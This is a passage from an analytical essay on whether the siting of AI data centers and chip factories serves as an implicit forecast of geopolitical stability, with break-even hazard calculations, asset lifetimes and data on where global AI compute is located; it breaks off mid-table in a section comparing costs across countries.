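# Data Center and Chip Factory Locations as Forecasts of Geopolitical Stability

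## Data centers, chip factories and the risks of a location

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. A fab, short for fabrication plant, is a factory that makes the semiconductor chips inside those computers. Either can cost tens of billions of dollars, and neither can be moved once built. Siting, the choice of country and place, therefore exposes the investment to the risks of one location for years. A war could destroy the facility, and a new law, possibly a foreign one, could cut it off from its chips or its customers.

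People who spend that much in a place presumably think such events unlikely, or at least unlikely enough to accept the risk. A map of data centers and chip factories might therefore show where well-informed companies expect peace and workable rules. An implicit forecast is an unstated belief that an outsider infers from an investment decision. Outsiders have a lot of investment to draw on. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet expect more than $700 billion in capital spending in 2026, most of it for data centers, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. The industry calls such companies hyperscalers because of the scale on which they run data centers.

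### Why the plants stay put

The campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, is a typical large data center. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, it will cost $32 billion for construction and computing equipment, cover 875 acres, take about two years to build and use roughly one gigawatt of electricity, as much as Seattle. Its computing cabinets are a little over two meters tall, and each holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation). One cabinet draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to large chillers outdoors. Power comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, with diesel generators as backup.

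In principle, a company could move its server cabinets to another site, but not the substation, cooling plant, land or permits, and the cabinets would be useless until the new site had a spare gigawatt of power. Selling the data center would not help much if the trouble is local, since any buyer would face the same war or the same law. Money that the owner cannot recover by selling or moving the asset is a sunk cost.

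A fab is even harder to move. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a 70-foot-tall structure with 1,200 multimillion-dollar tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment, which takes some 6,000 construction workers three to five years to finish. Three of its four levels support the clean room, the nearly dust-free hall where production happens. Intel's figure of about $10 billion is out of date for the most advanced plants. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* reports an estimate by the consultancy IBS that a fab for 2-nanometer chips would cost $28 billion, $8 billion more than one for the previous generation. Most of the increase pays for extra machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

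The building accounts for only 20% to 30% of a fab's cost (Quartz, 2026), and close to two thirds of that goes to air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water. Chipmakers sell used tools to one another, but a company that moved its tools elsewhere would have to build another clean room and then spend months getting the process to work again.

### How long each part lasts

About a third of the money spent on a data center is multi-decade investment, although the whole sum is commonly described that way. Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion buys computing hardware and $14 billion buys everything else. The proportion was similar at Microsoft, whose chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in the July earnings call (Microsoft, 2026) that roughly two thirds of that quarter's $41 billion in capital spending went on short-lived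 assets, mainly processors. According to Directions on Microsoft (2025), the short-lived share was about half in the autumn of 2025.

Companies write off hardware over five or six years, charging part of its cost against profits each year. Amazon (2026) reports five to six years for servers, up to forty for buildings, and ten to thirteen for heavy equipment, which is probably the category closest to generators and cooling plant. At the end of 2025, the whole company, including its warehouses, owned $172 billion of servers and networking gear and $155 billion of land and buildings. A year earlier, the land and buildings total was the larger of the two.

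Even five years may overstate the chips' useful life. The investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is realistic, and estimates that the big cloud companies' earnings will be overstated by more than $176 billion from 2026 on as a result. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, replied that its customers' experience supports four to six years, according to the National Law Review. Both have something to gain from their answers. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate of some servers' useful life from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, according to the filing language in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, while Meta lengthened its own estimate. In a cost model by Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

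| Part | Share of the cost | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, servers, networking | About two thirds of a data center | 5–6 years in the accounts of Amazon; 2–3 according to Burry |
| Generators, transformers, cooling | Most of the remaining third | 10–13 years, if Amazon's "heavy equipment" is a fair guide |
| Data center buildings | A small part of the remaining third | 25 years at Microsoft (15 until mid-2026); up to 40 at Amazon |
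| Power plants and grid links | Often on a utility's books | Usually three decades or more |
| Fab tools | 70–80% of a fab | 5–8 years in chipmakers' accounts, often much longer in use |
| Fab building and clean room | 20–30% of a fab | Decades |

The second row uses figures from the brokerage Bernstein in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, where mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of total spending. Generators and turbines account for about 6%, transformers 5%, backup batteries and their electronics 4%, and cooling 4%.

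These lifetimes affect what an outsider can infer from a siting decision. Suppose the $30 billion of hardware lasts five years and the other $14 billion lasts 25. Three years after opening, the owner has written off $18 billion of the hardware and less than $2 billion of the rest. The book value at risk has fallen from $44 billion to about $24 billion, and it keeps falling until the owner buys another generation of chips for the same site. The original siting decision therefore implies a fairly firm belief about the next five years but only a weak one about the next 25.

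Builders can also delay some of their spending. When an analyst asked how Microsoft would cope with a glut of data centers, Hood answered that the company can "late bind" its more expensive components, putting up the building and ordering the chips later. Hood was talking about demand, but a company worried about a neighboring country's army could delay in the same way. The new 25-year life of Microsoft's buildings is a single accounting estimate for the whole company, not a forecast about any country. Hood attributed it to operating history and expected use.

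Fabs are a longer-term investment than data centers. The owner waits three to five years for the first chip, and old fabs commonly keep making less advanced chips long after their tools have fully depreciated.

### Who has something at stake

So far "the company" has meant whoever pays, but one site can involve up to seven parties, which stand to lose different things over different periods. *AI Data Centers*, a white paper from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) by Werlé, Hamady and colleagues (2025), describes deals that involve nearly all of them.

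- The owner holds the land and buildings, and has the most to lose if the place becomes unusable.
- The operator runs the data center or sells its cloud services. Owner and operator are often the same hyperscaler.
- The tenant rents the capacity. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing services between November 2026 and May 2033 whether it uses them or not, Herrera reports. That is longer than a generation of chips lasts and about a quarter of the life of a building.
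- The chip supplier, usually Nvidia, normally collects its money around delivery. What happens to the site in year four is mostly somebody else's problem.
- Lenders carry the risk until their loans fall due. JP Morgan Chase and Mitsubishi UFJ led a $38 billion debt sale for two data centers linked to the cloud company Oracle.
- The host government provides land, permits and often tax relief, and its law applies on the ground.
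- The chip supplier's home government, which for Nvidia means the United States, can require a license before advanced chips go abroad. A rule of this kind is an export control.

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how far the roles can be split among different parties. Meta agreed to sell 80% of the project in a $27 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl and to lease the computing capacity back. Werlé and colleagues point out that much of the capital risk has passed to Blue Owl. Because the campus is in the United States, the last two parties on the list are the same government. They are separate governments in Abu Dhabi, where American companies are to fill most of a planned five-gigawatt campus, and either one could stop the project.

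This makes it harder to treat a location as an implicit forecast, because someone has to be making the forecast. Based on figures from its July call, Microsoft's $678 billion of contracted future business has an average duration of only 2.3 years, so most of its customers are not forecasting conditions in the 2040s. Anthropic's commitment is longer, but it is to a supplier, and Microsoft largely chooses the country. The owner of the buildings, whoever paid for the power plant, and the host government have decades at stake, and the host government cannot move elsewhere.

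### Two different things to expect

Geopolitical risk is the chance that war, coercion or hostile state action damages an investment. The most obvious form is physical damage, as when Iranian strikes hit data centers in the Gulf in 2026. Data centers are easy targets because their cooling equipment has to sit outdoors, and Epoch AI notes that it is clearly visible in satellite images. For chip factories, concern about physical damage centers on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

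Rule fragmentation is the splitting of the world into blocs with different rules on chips, data and AI. It can make a site uneconomical without damaging it physically, even when the rules come from a foreign government. For example, ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that building a 400-megawatt data center costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. But American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and the Chinese hardware used instead is less efficient.

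Analysts often fail to separate the risk of war from a location's other risks. In November 2025, Werlé and colleagues listed "low risk" among the Gulf's advantages because the region has few natural disasters and its rules let data flow freely. They did not factor in war, although they name geopolitical vulnerability among the things that investors check.

Fear of war keeps builders away from a place, but fear of diverging rules may bring them in, because a government or bank that doubts its future access to foreign computing will pay for compute (processing capacity for AI) at home. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told analysts in July that sovereignty was increasingly on customers' minds, and announced that the models of the French developer Mistral would run on Microsoft systems with no outside connection. Werlé and colleagues expect about 35% of the world's data center power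 capacity to be outside the United States by 2028, and the first reason they give is the drive for AI sovereignty. A new data center in Europe may be a sign that its builder expects the rules to diverge further.

### Why a company might build in a place it does not trust

Data center and chip factory locations may work as forecasts because companies risk money on them. Executives will publicly praise the stability of any host country, but they will not invest billions there if they privately expect missile attacks. However, they also have reasons to build that are unrelated to stability, which makes their choices harder to interpret.

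Apart from political risk, electricity is the main influence on where data centers are built. Epoch AI expects American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 5% of power generation in the United States but 50% in France and 90% in Britain. France and Britain would therefore host fewer large sites even if every investor thought them the safest countries. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used language models to extract companies' reasons for choosing sites from corporate reports, policy documents and news coverage. They found that Microsoft and Oracle followed tax incentives and regulation, while Google and Meta followed renewable energy and good network connections. They also found "stable policy" among the regional attractions. However, companies rarely publish their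 fears about a host country, so a method that relies on published text will tend to miss them.

Subsidies raise the same doubt about fabs. Analysts at BCG argued in 2023 that advanced fabs would need more aggressive government support to be viable. If so, a fab's location partly reflects which governments offered subsidies. Political pressure is harder to measure. Werlé and colleagues attribute a series of data center announcements in the Middle East to President Trump's 2025 visit, among other events. A company that promises a data center during a state visit may want goodwill in Washington as much as computing capacity in the region.

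Location is still informative, because a builder who chooses a site for its power must also find the danger there tolerable. A comparison of costs can suggest how much danger that is by estimating the break-even hazard, which is the extra yearly chance of loss at which a cheaper, riskier site is worth no more than a safe one. Cheaper electricity justifies little extra risk. With the inputs of the Epoch AI cost model, a one-gigawatt site uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year out of a total annual cost of $8.5 billion, so even free power would save only about 7%. An earlier opening is worth more than cheap power. Microsoft was still telling investors in October 2026 that demand exceeded supply, and a company in that position might accept a good deal of risk for a site that can open a year sooner.

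## What a location choice can reveal in theory

A simplified choice between two sites shows how much an outsider can learn from where a company builds. Suppose a company can build the same data center in either of two countries for the same price. In the safer country it would earn a margin (revenue minus running costs) of m dollars a year. In the riskier country it would earn m + d, where the extra d might come from cheaper power or lower taxes. The riskier country also has an extra hazard rate, h, which is the added yearly chance that a war, a confiscation or a ban ends the site's earnings for good.

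### The break-even hazard

A dollar next year is worth less to the company than a dollar today. With a discount rate r, a dollar due in t years is worth e^(-rt) now. If the site lasts T years, its earnings in the safer country are worth m × A(r) today, where

A(x) = (1 - e^(-xT)) / x

In the riskier country, the dollar due in year t arrives only if the site has survived until then, and the chance of that is e^(-ht). Multiplying the two terms gives e^(-(r + h)t), so the hazard works exactly like an addition to the discount rate. The building cost is the same in both countries and drops out of the comparison. The two sites tie when

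(m + d) × A(r + h) = m × A(r)

The h that solves this equation is the break-even hazard.

With a discount rate of 10% and an extra margin of 10%, A(r) is 3.93 for an asset that lasts five years. The riskier site pays 1.1 times as much, so the two sites are equally valuable when A(r + h) is 3.58. This happens when r + h is 14.2%, so the break-even hazard is about 4.2% a year. For an asset that lasts twenty years, it is about 1.4%. The break-even hazard is lower for the longer-lived asset because the company waits longer for its money. Weighted by present value, the average dollar arrives after 2.3 years for the five-year asset and 6.9 years for the twenty-year asset. Dividing the 10% extra margin by those waits gives nearly the same hazards.

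| Extra margin at the riskier site | Break-even hazard, 5-year asset | Break-even hazard, 20-year asset |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% a year | 0.7% a year |
| 10% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 10.2% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 19.3% | 6.7% |

Adding a hazard to the discount rate is a standard method. *Political Risk Spreads* (Bekaert, Harvey and colleagues, 2014) uses a version with yearly steps, in which a 10% chance of total loss each year is equivalent to 11.1 extra percentage points on the discount rate. The shortcut requires that nothing is recoverable and that the hazard stays constant, but real events often leave some value intact. If the disaster in the five-year example permanently halved the site's earnings instead of ending them, the break-even hazard would be about 9.1%.

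The same analysis applies to the loss of a favorable rule. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, modeled an investor who moves capital in response to a reform that the government might later reverse. If moving in and out again costs three quarters of the price of the capital, a 10% yearly chance of reversal requires a subsidy of 7.5 percentage points a year to offset the risk, which he put at two to three times a reasonable real interest rate. A reform that adds 10 points to the return attracts investment only if investors put the yearly chance of reversal below 13.3%. An American license that lets advanced chips into a country resembles such a reform, because a later administration can withdraw it.

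### Only an upper bound

A company that picks the riskier site in the five-year example shows that it believes the extra hazard is below 4.2% a year, but it would build whether it believed 4% or 0.1%. A hazard of 4.2% a year adds up to a 19% chance of losing the site within five years. For the twenty-year asset, the yearly threshold is lower, but the chance of loss over the whole life is higher, about 25%. So a company could build while believing it had a one in five chance of losing the site.

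A refusal gives a lower bound in the same way, so the choices of companies with different potential gains can bound the hazard from both sides. Suppose one company would earn 5% more in a country and stays away, while another would earn 25% more and goes in. If both have five-year assets and the same beliefs, their choices imply that they put the extra hazard between 2.1% and 10.2%. Entry is most informative when a company has little to gain, because the upper bound is then lowest.

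Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that observed choices usually fit many combinations of preferences and beliefs. In one of his examples, a player offers to share a sum of money with another player, who can refuse and leave both with nothing. Experimenters have often taken an even split as evidence that the player values fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six types of player, who differed in how much they cared about the other player and what they thought the other would accept. Four of the six offered an even split, and two of those four cared only about their own winnings. Similarly, a company may enter a risky country because it thinks the danger is small or because the profits are large.

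Manski would rather ask people directly for their probabilities. That works for surveys of students and workers, but if an executive publicly put the yearly chance of war at 3%, the host government would soon object. He also doubts that decision makers' beliefs are generally accurate, since they have the same patchy evidence as everyone else. Even a perfectly recovered implicit forecast would therefore show only what the company believed, which could be wrong.

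### Waiting and building in stages

This section has so far assumed that the company must build now or never. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains what changes when it can wait. In its example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At a 10% interest rate, building today has an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected profit of $386 in today's money. The $86 difference is the value of being able to wait, which the company gives up if it builds today. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) found that under ordinary conditions a company should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

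The same reasoning applies to war. Suppose a site costs $10 billion and is worth $13 billion, unless war breaks out within a year and makes it worthless. If the company must decide today, it will build if it puts the chance of war below 23%. If it can instead wait a year to see whether war breaks out and then build the same site, building today makes sense only if it puts the chance below about 2.7%. Building immediately is therefore much stronger evidence of confidence when the company could have waited with little loss.

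AI companies usually cannot wait. If a year's delay cuts the value of the site from $13 billion to $11 billion because competitors have taken the customers, the threshold goes back up to about 17%. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) values an idle GPU at its rental price of $2.40 an hour. At that rate, opening a 100,000-GPU site a year late costs its owner about $2.1 billion in lost computing. A rush into a region by AI companies therefore reveals less about their view of the region than a rush by, say, steelmakers would.

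A company that builds in stages can make progress while keeping some of its flexibility. The first phase of a large campus earns money and tests the host country, and the company can decide about the other phases later. An outsider should therefore count the phases under construction and give little weight to the announced total. But a plan with phases does not always leave the company free to stop. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 paper on how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management literature that an option requires a credible right to continue, a limited loss and a real decision later. A developer has little left to decide if it has already signed for all the electricity or promised the whole campus to a head of state.

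It is less clear how much this matters in practice. *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment* (Pindyck and Solimano, 1993) compares developing and industrialized countries and finds that uncertainty about the profitability of capital reduces investment only moderately, with the largest effect in developing countries. Its measure of uncertainty also had little correlation with the usual indices of political instability, so it is risky to assume that investors necessarily see a politically unstable country as an uncertain place to invest.

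### The host's leverage after construction

In the break-even equation, the hazard is the same every year. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that it changes once the company has spent its money. Beforehand the company can go elsewhere, so the host government offers good terms. Afterward the plant can't be moved, and the government can raise taxes, add conditions or take the plant over. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. He had mines and oil fields in mind, and the nationalizations of the 1970s seemed to prove him right. Rich democracies also change the terms. For example, Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982 (Thomas and Worrall, *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, 1990).

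Thomas and Worrall also collect figures on past expropriations, which can be compared with the break-even hazard. Between 1960 and 1976, 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership. Those firms made up 4.4% of the countries' foreign-owned stock by book value, or about 0.3% a year. That is well under the 1.4% a year at which a twenty-year asset with a 10% bonus breaks even. A different count, for 1956 to 1972, put uncompensated seizures at nearly 20% of all assets, or more than 1% a year, mostly because of Cuba. After 1978 there were no major expropriations for about a decade. Because expropriations come in waves, historical averages are a weak guide to the risk. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) recounts Vernon's frustration at not having foreseen the oil crisis of 1973–74.

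Many bargains did not go as Vernon's theory predicts. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes two American copper companies that Chile nationalized in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received nothing. Foreign carmakers in Mexico gained bargaining power after they arrived, because local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them. In the broadest test, *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found no general tendency for manufacturers' bargains to decay. Where technology keeps changing, the host country's leverage grows very slowly, if at all.

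Thomas and Worrall explain part of this with a model in which the host government can always seize the plant and no court can stop it. Only the prospect of further investment restrains the government. Under the best agreement that both sides will keep, investment starts too low and rises over time, and the host receives its income late. Companies have behaved in roughly this way. Chemical manufacturers accepted less efficient plants so they would have something new to offer when a government pressed them, and Imperial Oil split a Canadian oil sands project into six stages after a change in national energy policy.

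Data centers fit this pattern better than mines do. Their chips need replacing after about five years and host governments cannot make them, so a government that seized a campus would be left with aging processors. Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* says that the Gulf states have an important part of the infrastructure, while the United States has the advanced chips, the models and the companies that can run them. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* notes that Washington attached strict security and reporting conditions when it approved exports of advanced Nvidia chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain in late 2025.

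A company may build a data center in a country whose government it does not much trust, because it trusts its own control over the next shipment of chips. The data center is therefore not reliable evidence of general political confidence. A company planning a port or refinery in the same country lacks that control, so it should not treat the data center as a forecast for its own project.

### Advantages that outsiders cannot see

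The break-even hazard depends on d, which companies rarely disclose. Even the cost of solar power is hard to estimate from outside. Newkirk and colleagues modeled off-grid solar power with batteries across the United States. In their model, power costs $0.21 per kilowatt-hour at a dry site in western Colorado and $0.61 at a foggy one in northern California, though both get about the same sunlight in a year. The costs differ because the batteries have to last through the worst run of cloudy days, which a map of average sunshine doesn't show.

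The value of speed can change the ranking of options. On energy costs alone, a grid connection was generally cheaper than the off-grid systems. But it took two and a half to five years, depending on the region, while solar with batteries took two years. Once Newkirk and colleagues added the value of the computing lost during the wait, a solar power system running on direct current was the cheapest option at 85% of locations. That result also depends on how much a company thinks an hour of computing is worth, which is private information.

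The break-even calculation also applies when the riskier site's advantage is an earlier opening. Suppose it opens a year earlier but is otherwise no more profitable, and the chips become obsolete on the same date at either site. A company that chooses the safer site then loses the first of five years of earnings. With a 10% discount rate, the break-even hazard is about 12.8% a year, three times the figure for a 10% bonus. The scope for such gains abroad is large. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) estimates that placing computing wherever in the world power is available could relieve more than 95% of the capacity that faces connection delays. The estimate leaves out energy security and data security, which are among the reasons a company might hesitate to build abroad.

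The best reply is to study how companies change their plans. A company's original choice depends on both costs and beliefs, but an unexpected war does not change the sunshine, the land or the distance to customers. If the company then shrinks, delays or redesigns its project, as happened with the Abu Dhabi campus, the change probably reflects a new view of the danger. In later work Manski urged economists to measure how people revise their expectations after unexpected shocks, which applies the same idea to surveys.

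Changes of plan are also hard to interpret, because a company that stays may simply be using what it has already paid for. EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC* reported after the Iran war began that investors, hyperscalers and AI developers were still committed to more than $80 billion of data centers in the Gulf. Epoch AI's costs for a one-gigawatt site include $14 billion of buildings and power equipment. If these last 25 years, an owner who puts new chips into the existing site saves about $1.5 billion a year compared with building elsewhere. When the site earns just enough to cover its capital costs, that saving alone justifies an extra hazard of about 8% a year. So a company could stay, and even buy new chips, at a level of danger that would have stopped it from building there originally.

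Departures are more informative but not conclusive. In the theoretical model in *The Resilience of FDI to Natural Disasters through Industrial Linkages* (2022), foreign companies stay after a small shock because the host country still pays better than the alternative, but uncertainty about when a shock will come can drive them out before anything has happened. Companies may also leave because demand has fallen. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns that a correction in the AI market could reduce the value of a data center's chips, power contracts or location. A canceled project near a war zone is stronger evidence of concern about the war if the same company went ahead with its other projects in the same months.

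### Losses that fall on someone else

The ceiling on h holds only if the company that chooses the site would bear the loss. Often a host government's investment fund, a public insurer or the taxpayer would bear part of it. If someone else covers half of the lost earnings for free, the break-even hazard in the five-year example rises from 4.2% to 9.1%, as it would if the disaster were half as bad. With full compensation there is no ceiling, and the hazard no longer limits where the company builds.

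According to Eden, Vernon suspected in the 1990s that political risk insurance from two public bodies, the World Bank Group's MIGA and the American agency OPIC, was encouraging companies to rush into large Asian utility projects, where they might later face the obsolescing bargain. Underpriced insurance makes a company's choice of location less informative, but a company that pays a full market premium still bears the cost of the risk, so its choice still is. The premium is also evidence of the risk.

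An outsider can find out who would lose money if the project failed, and treat the location choice as theirs. This means reading the financing documents, where they are public, to see who guarantees the loans, how long the loans run, and what the insurance excludes. A bank that lends for seven years without a guarantee has judged the risk acceptable over that period. A national investment fund that pays for a campus at home reveals much less about expected stability, because it would probably have supported the project unless it expected a catastrophe.

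### Sites that hedge one another

A company with many sites may choose a country because its risks differ from those elsewhere. BCG describes data center operators spreading across more countries partly to manage risk. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of disaster at 2% in one country and 5% in another. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing everything in the same year is 0.1% if it builds in both countries, compared with 2% if it builds only in the safer one. A company that could not survive a total loss might build the second site even if that site earned no extra margin. The break-even equation would then give a ceiling of zero for the second country, even though the company considers it more dangerous.

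The share of a company's capacity in a region reveals more about its expectations than the presence of a site there. A hyperscaler with 3% of its capacity in a region is diversifying or reaching local customers, and it can absorb the loss if it misjudged the region's stability. One with a third of its capacity there is relying heavily on the region staying stable. The type of work also matters. *Moving bits instead of watts* distinguishes work that can tolerate a delay in reaching the user, which can run almost anywhere, from interactive services that must stay close to customers. If a company could move a site's work to another country within a day, it risks little there beyond the hardware. A location choice is clearer evidence of a company's expectations when the company has only one site or keeps something irreplaceable at the site it chose.

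### Sites that change the odds

The hardest problem is that building can make conflict or confiscation more or less likely. Rodrik assumes that a reform is less likely to be reversed as investment rises, because companies that have invested lobby to keep it, exports strengthen the country's foreign reserves, and economic growth brings in tax revenue. In the same country, the reform could then last because investors expect it to and invest, or fail because they expect it to fail and stay away. A cluster of data centers might therefore look like a shared forecast of stability when the companies are supplying part of that stability by building there.

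Building data centers and chip factories can also change the risk of war. The best-known example is Taiwan's "silicon shield", the idea that its chip factories deter an attack. CSIS argues that AI infrastructure will bind Washington to the Gulf more tightly than its official strategy acknowledges, which might discourage an attack or at least make an American response more likely. But the infrastructure also gives an enemy new targets, and CSIS names data centers, power plants and undersea cables as possible targets for Iran and its allies. Investment can also increase the risk of confiscation. Thomas and Worrall point out that the more a company invests, the greater the temptation to seize the investment. Theory alone does not settle which of these effects is larger.

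A company that chooses a region for its data centers is judging how safe the region will be once they are there, and their presence may itself attract protection. This matters less than it seems to someone who only wants to know whether the region will stay peaceful, because the data centers will be there. But the choice doesn't show that the region was safe to begin with, or that it would stay safe if the companies left. Small projects help separate the region's existing safety from the effect of the data centers. A local bank that rents a modest server hall will not change any army's plans, so the bank takes the danger as given, although it may still benefit from whatever protection a giant campus next door attracts.

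## Where data centers are being built and the reasons besides safety

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

Canada and Norway have little of the capacity, but nobody would conclude that investors expect a war in Canada or a confiscation in Norway. Most of the pattern must have other causes. One is the nationality of the buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and American companies tend to build at home. Electricity, the wait for a grid connection, taxes, land and closeness to customers also matter. An outsider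 can infer investors' beliefs about stability only from the part of the pattern that these causes don't explain.

### Counting chips and counting buildings

The 72% figure comes mainly from customs records. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so analysts can follow the shipments from there, and Epoch AI adds the chips that China makes for itself. China has about 18% of the chips by number but only about 10% of the computing performance, because it relies on weaker chips.

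Customs records show where a shipment was declared, but chips sometimes go on to another country. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Relying on Malaysia's records alone would therefore overstate how many chips it hosts. Epoch AI separately estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Customs data also do not distinguish chips in use from chips in a warehouse.

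Epoch AI also counts data centers, which its researchers find through company announcements, news, social media and satellite images. According to its methodology, they estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost from the images, permits and company disclosures. Neighboring buildings, usually within 10 kilometers of each other, count as one data center if they run AI chips and share a hardware owner or an operator. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest operating site in November was New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second with 946 megawatts, and Abilene was third with 824.

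The list of sites is far from complete. In July it had more than 60 sites with about 27% of the world's AI compute, and three of the top 60 were in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). By September it had 86 sites and an estimated 44% (Epoch AI). Some of that growth presumably came from finding buildings that already existed, so a country's total can jump without any new construction. The gaps are probably worst where companies disclose least. Still, China does seem to lack giant sites. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

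An older database covers AI supercomputers, which are large clusters of AI chips that work together. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, had become marginal. In May 2025 the United States had almost three quarters of the performance, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on these clusters to chart existing and planned capacity. They treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds and leave China out of the planned totals because they lack information. They also assign some smaller projects without an opening date to 2030, so their total for that year is higher than what has been promised.

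Figures on planned sites need even more care. Chen and colleagues put more than 90% of the leading firms' projected AI capacity in North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific, but this is a prediction from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, which they asked where six American firms were likely to expand by 2030. They scored each region by multiplying its relevance in the texts they had collected by how positive those texts sounded, so polite remarks about a host country would raise the score. The prediction also leaves out OpenAI and SpaceX. The 90% figure is not surprising, since the three regions contain most of the world economy.

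Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* adds up announcements of gigawatt-scale projects. India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have 5 gigawatts each in announced projects, South Korea 4, Canada 3.6, Saudi Arabia 3.5 and Brazil 2.5. The total, almost 24 gigawatts, exceeds the 21 gigawatts that the *Compute Forecast* projects for Europe by 2031. The comparison favors the six countries because it sets announcements against a forecast of what Europe will build. Europe 2031 warns that multi-gigawatt projects in these countries may face a higher risk of failure than those in the United States or Europe. It still expects countries outside the United States, China and Europe to reach about 11% of global compute by the end of the decade.

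| Source | What it counts | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs data | Chips acquired since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10% | Smuggling and chips not yet in use |
| Epoch AI, site list | Large AI data centers | 86 sites in September 2026 | More than half of the world's compute |
| Pilz and colleagues | Known AI supercomputers up to 2025 | United States almost three quarters | Much of China |
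| Chen and colleagues | Likely sites of six firms to 2030 | Over 90% in three regions | Predicts sites from the tone of texts |
| Europe 2031 | Announced gigawatt-scale projects in six countries | Almost 24 gigawatts | Includes projects that may never be built |

These totals also mix two kinds of work, training models and running them for users. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) separated the two by checking which chips the big cloud companies offered in each country. "Compute North" countries had chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries had chips better suited to running finished models, and many countries had neither. Only 32 countries have any specialized AI data center, according to *Global Data Center Distribution by Region and Operator* (elchacal801), though that page does not name the study behind the number. A cloud region is weak evidence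 of scale, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating one as a large cluster. It reports documented facilities without calling them national totals.

### Speed against price

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to test explanations other than safety. It estimates the value of the same 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries, based on construction and equipment costs, power prices, taxes, revenue and the time needed to open. The estimate covers a twelve-year life plus the site's value afterward. The baseline leaves out the risk of war and confiscation, so it ranks countries by their appeal to builders who ignore both.

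Such a data center is worth about $10 billion in the United States. The table shows how much several changes would reduce that value.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| On-site gas turbines at twice the price | $168 million |
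| Cooling in a hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

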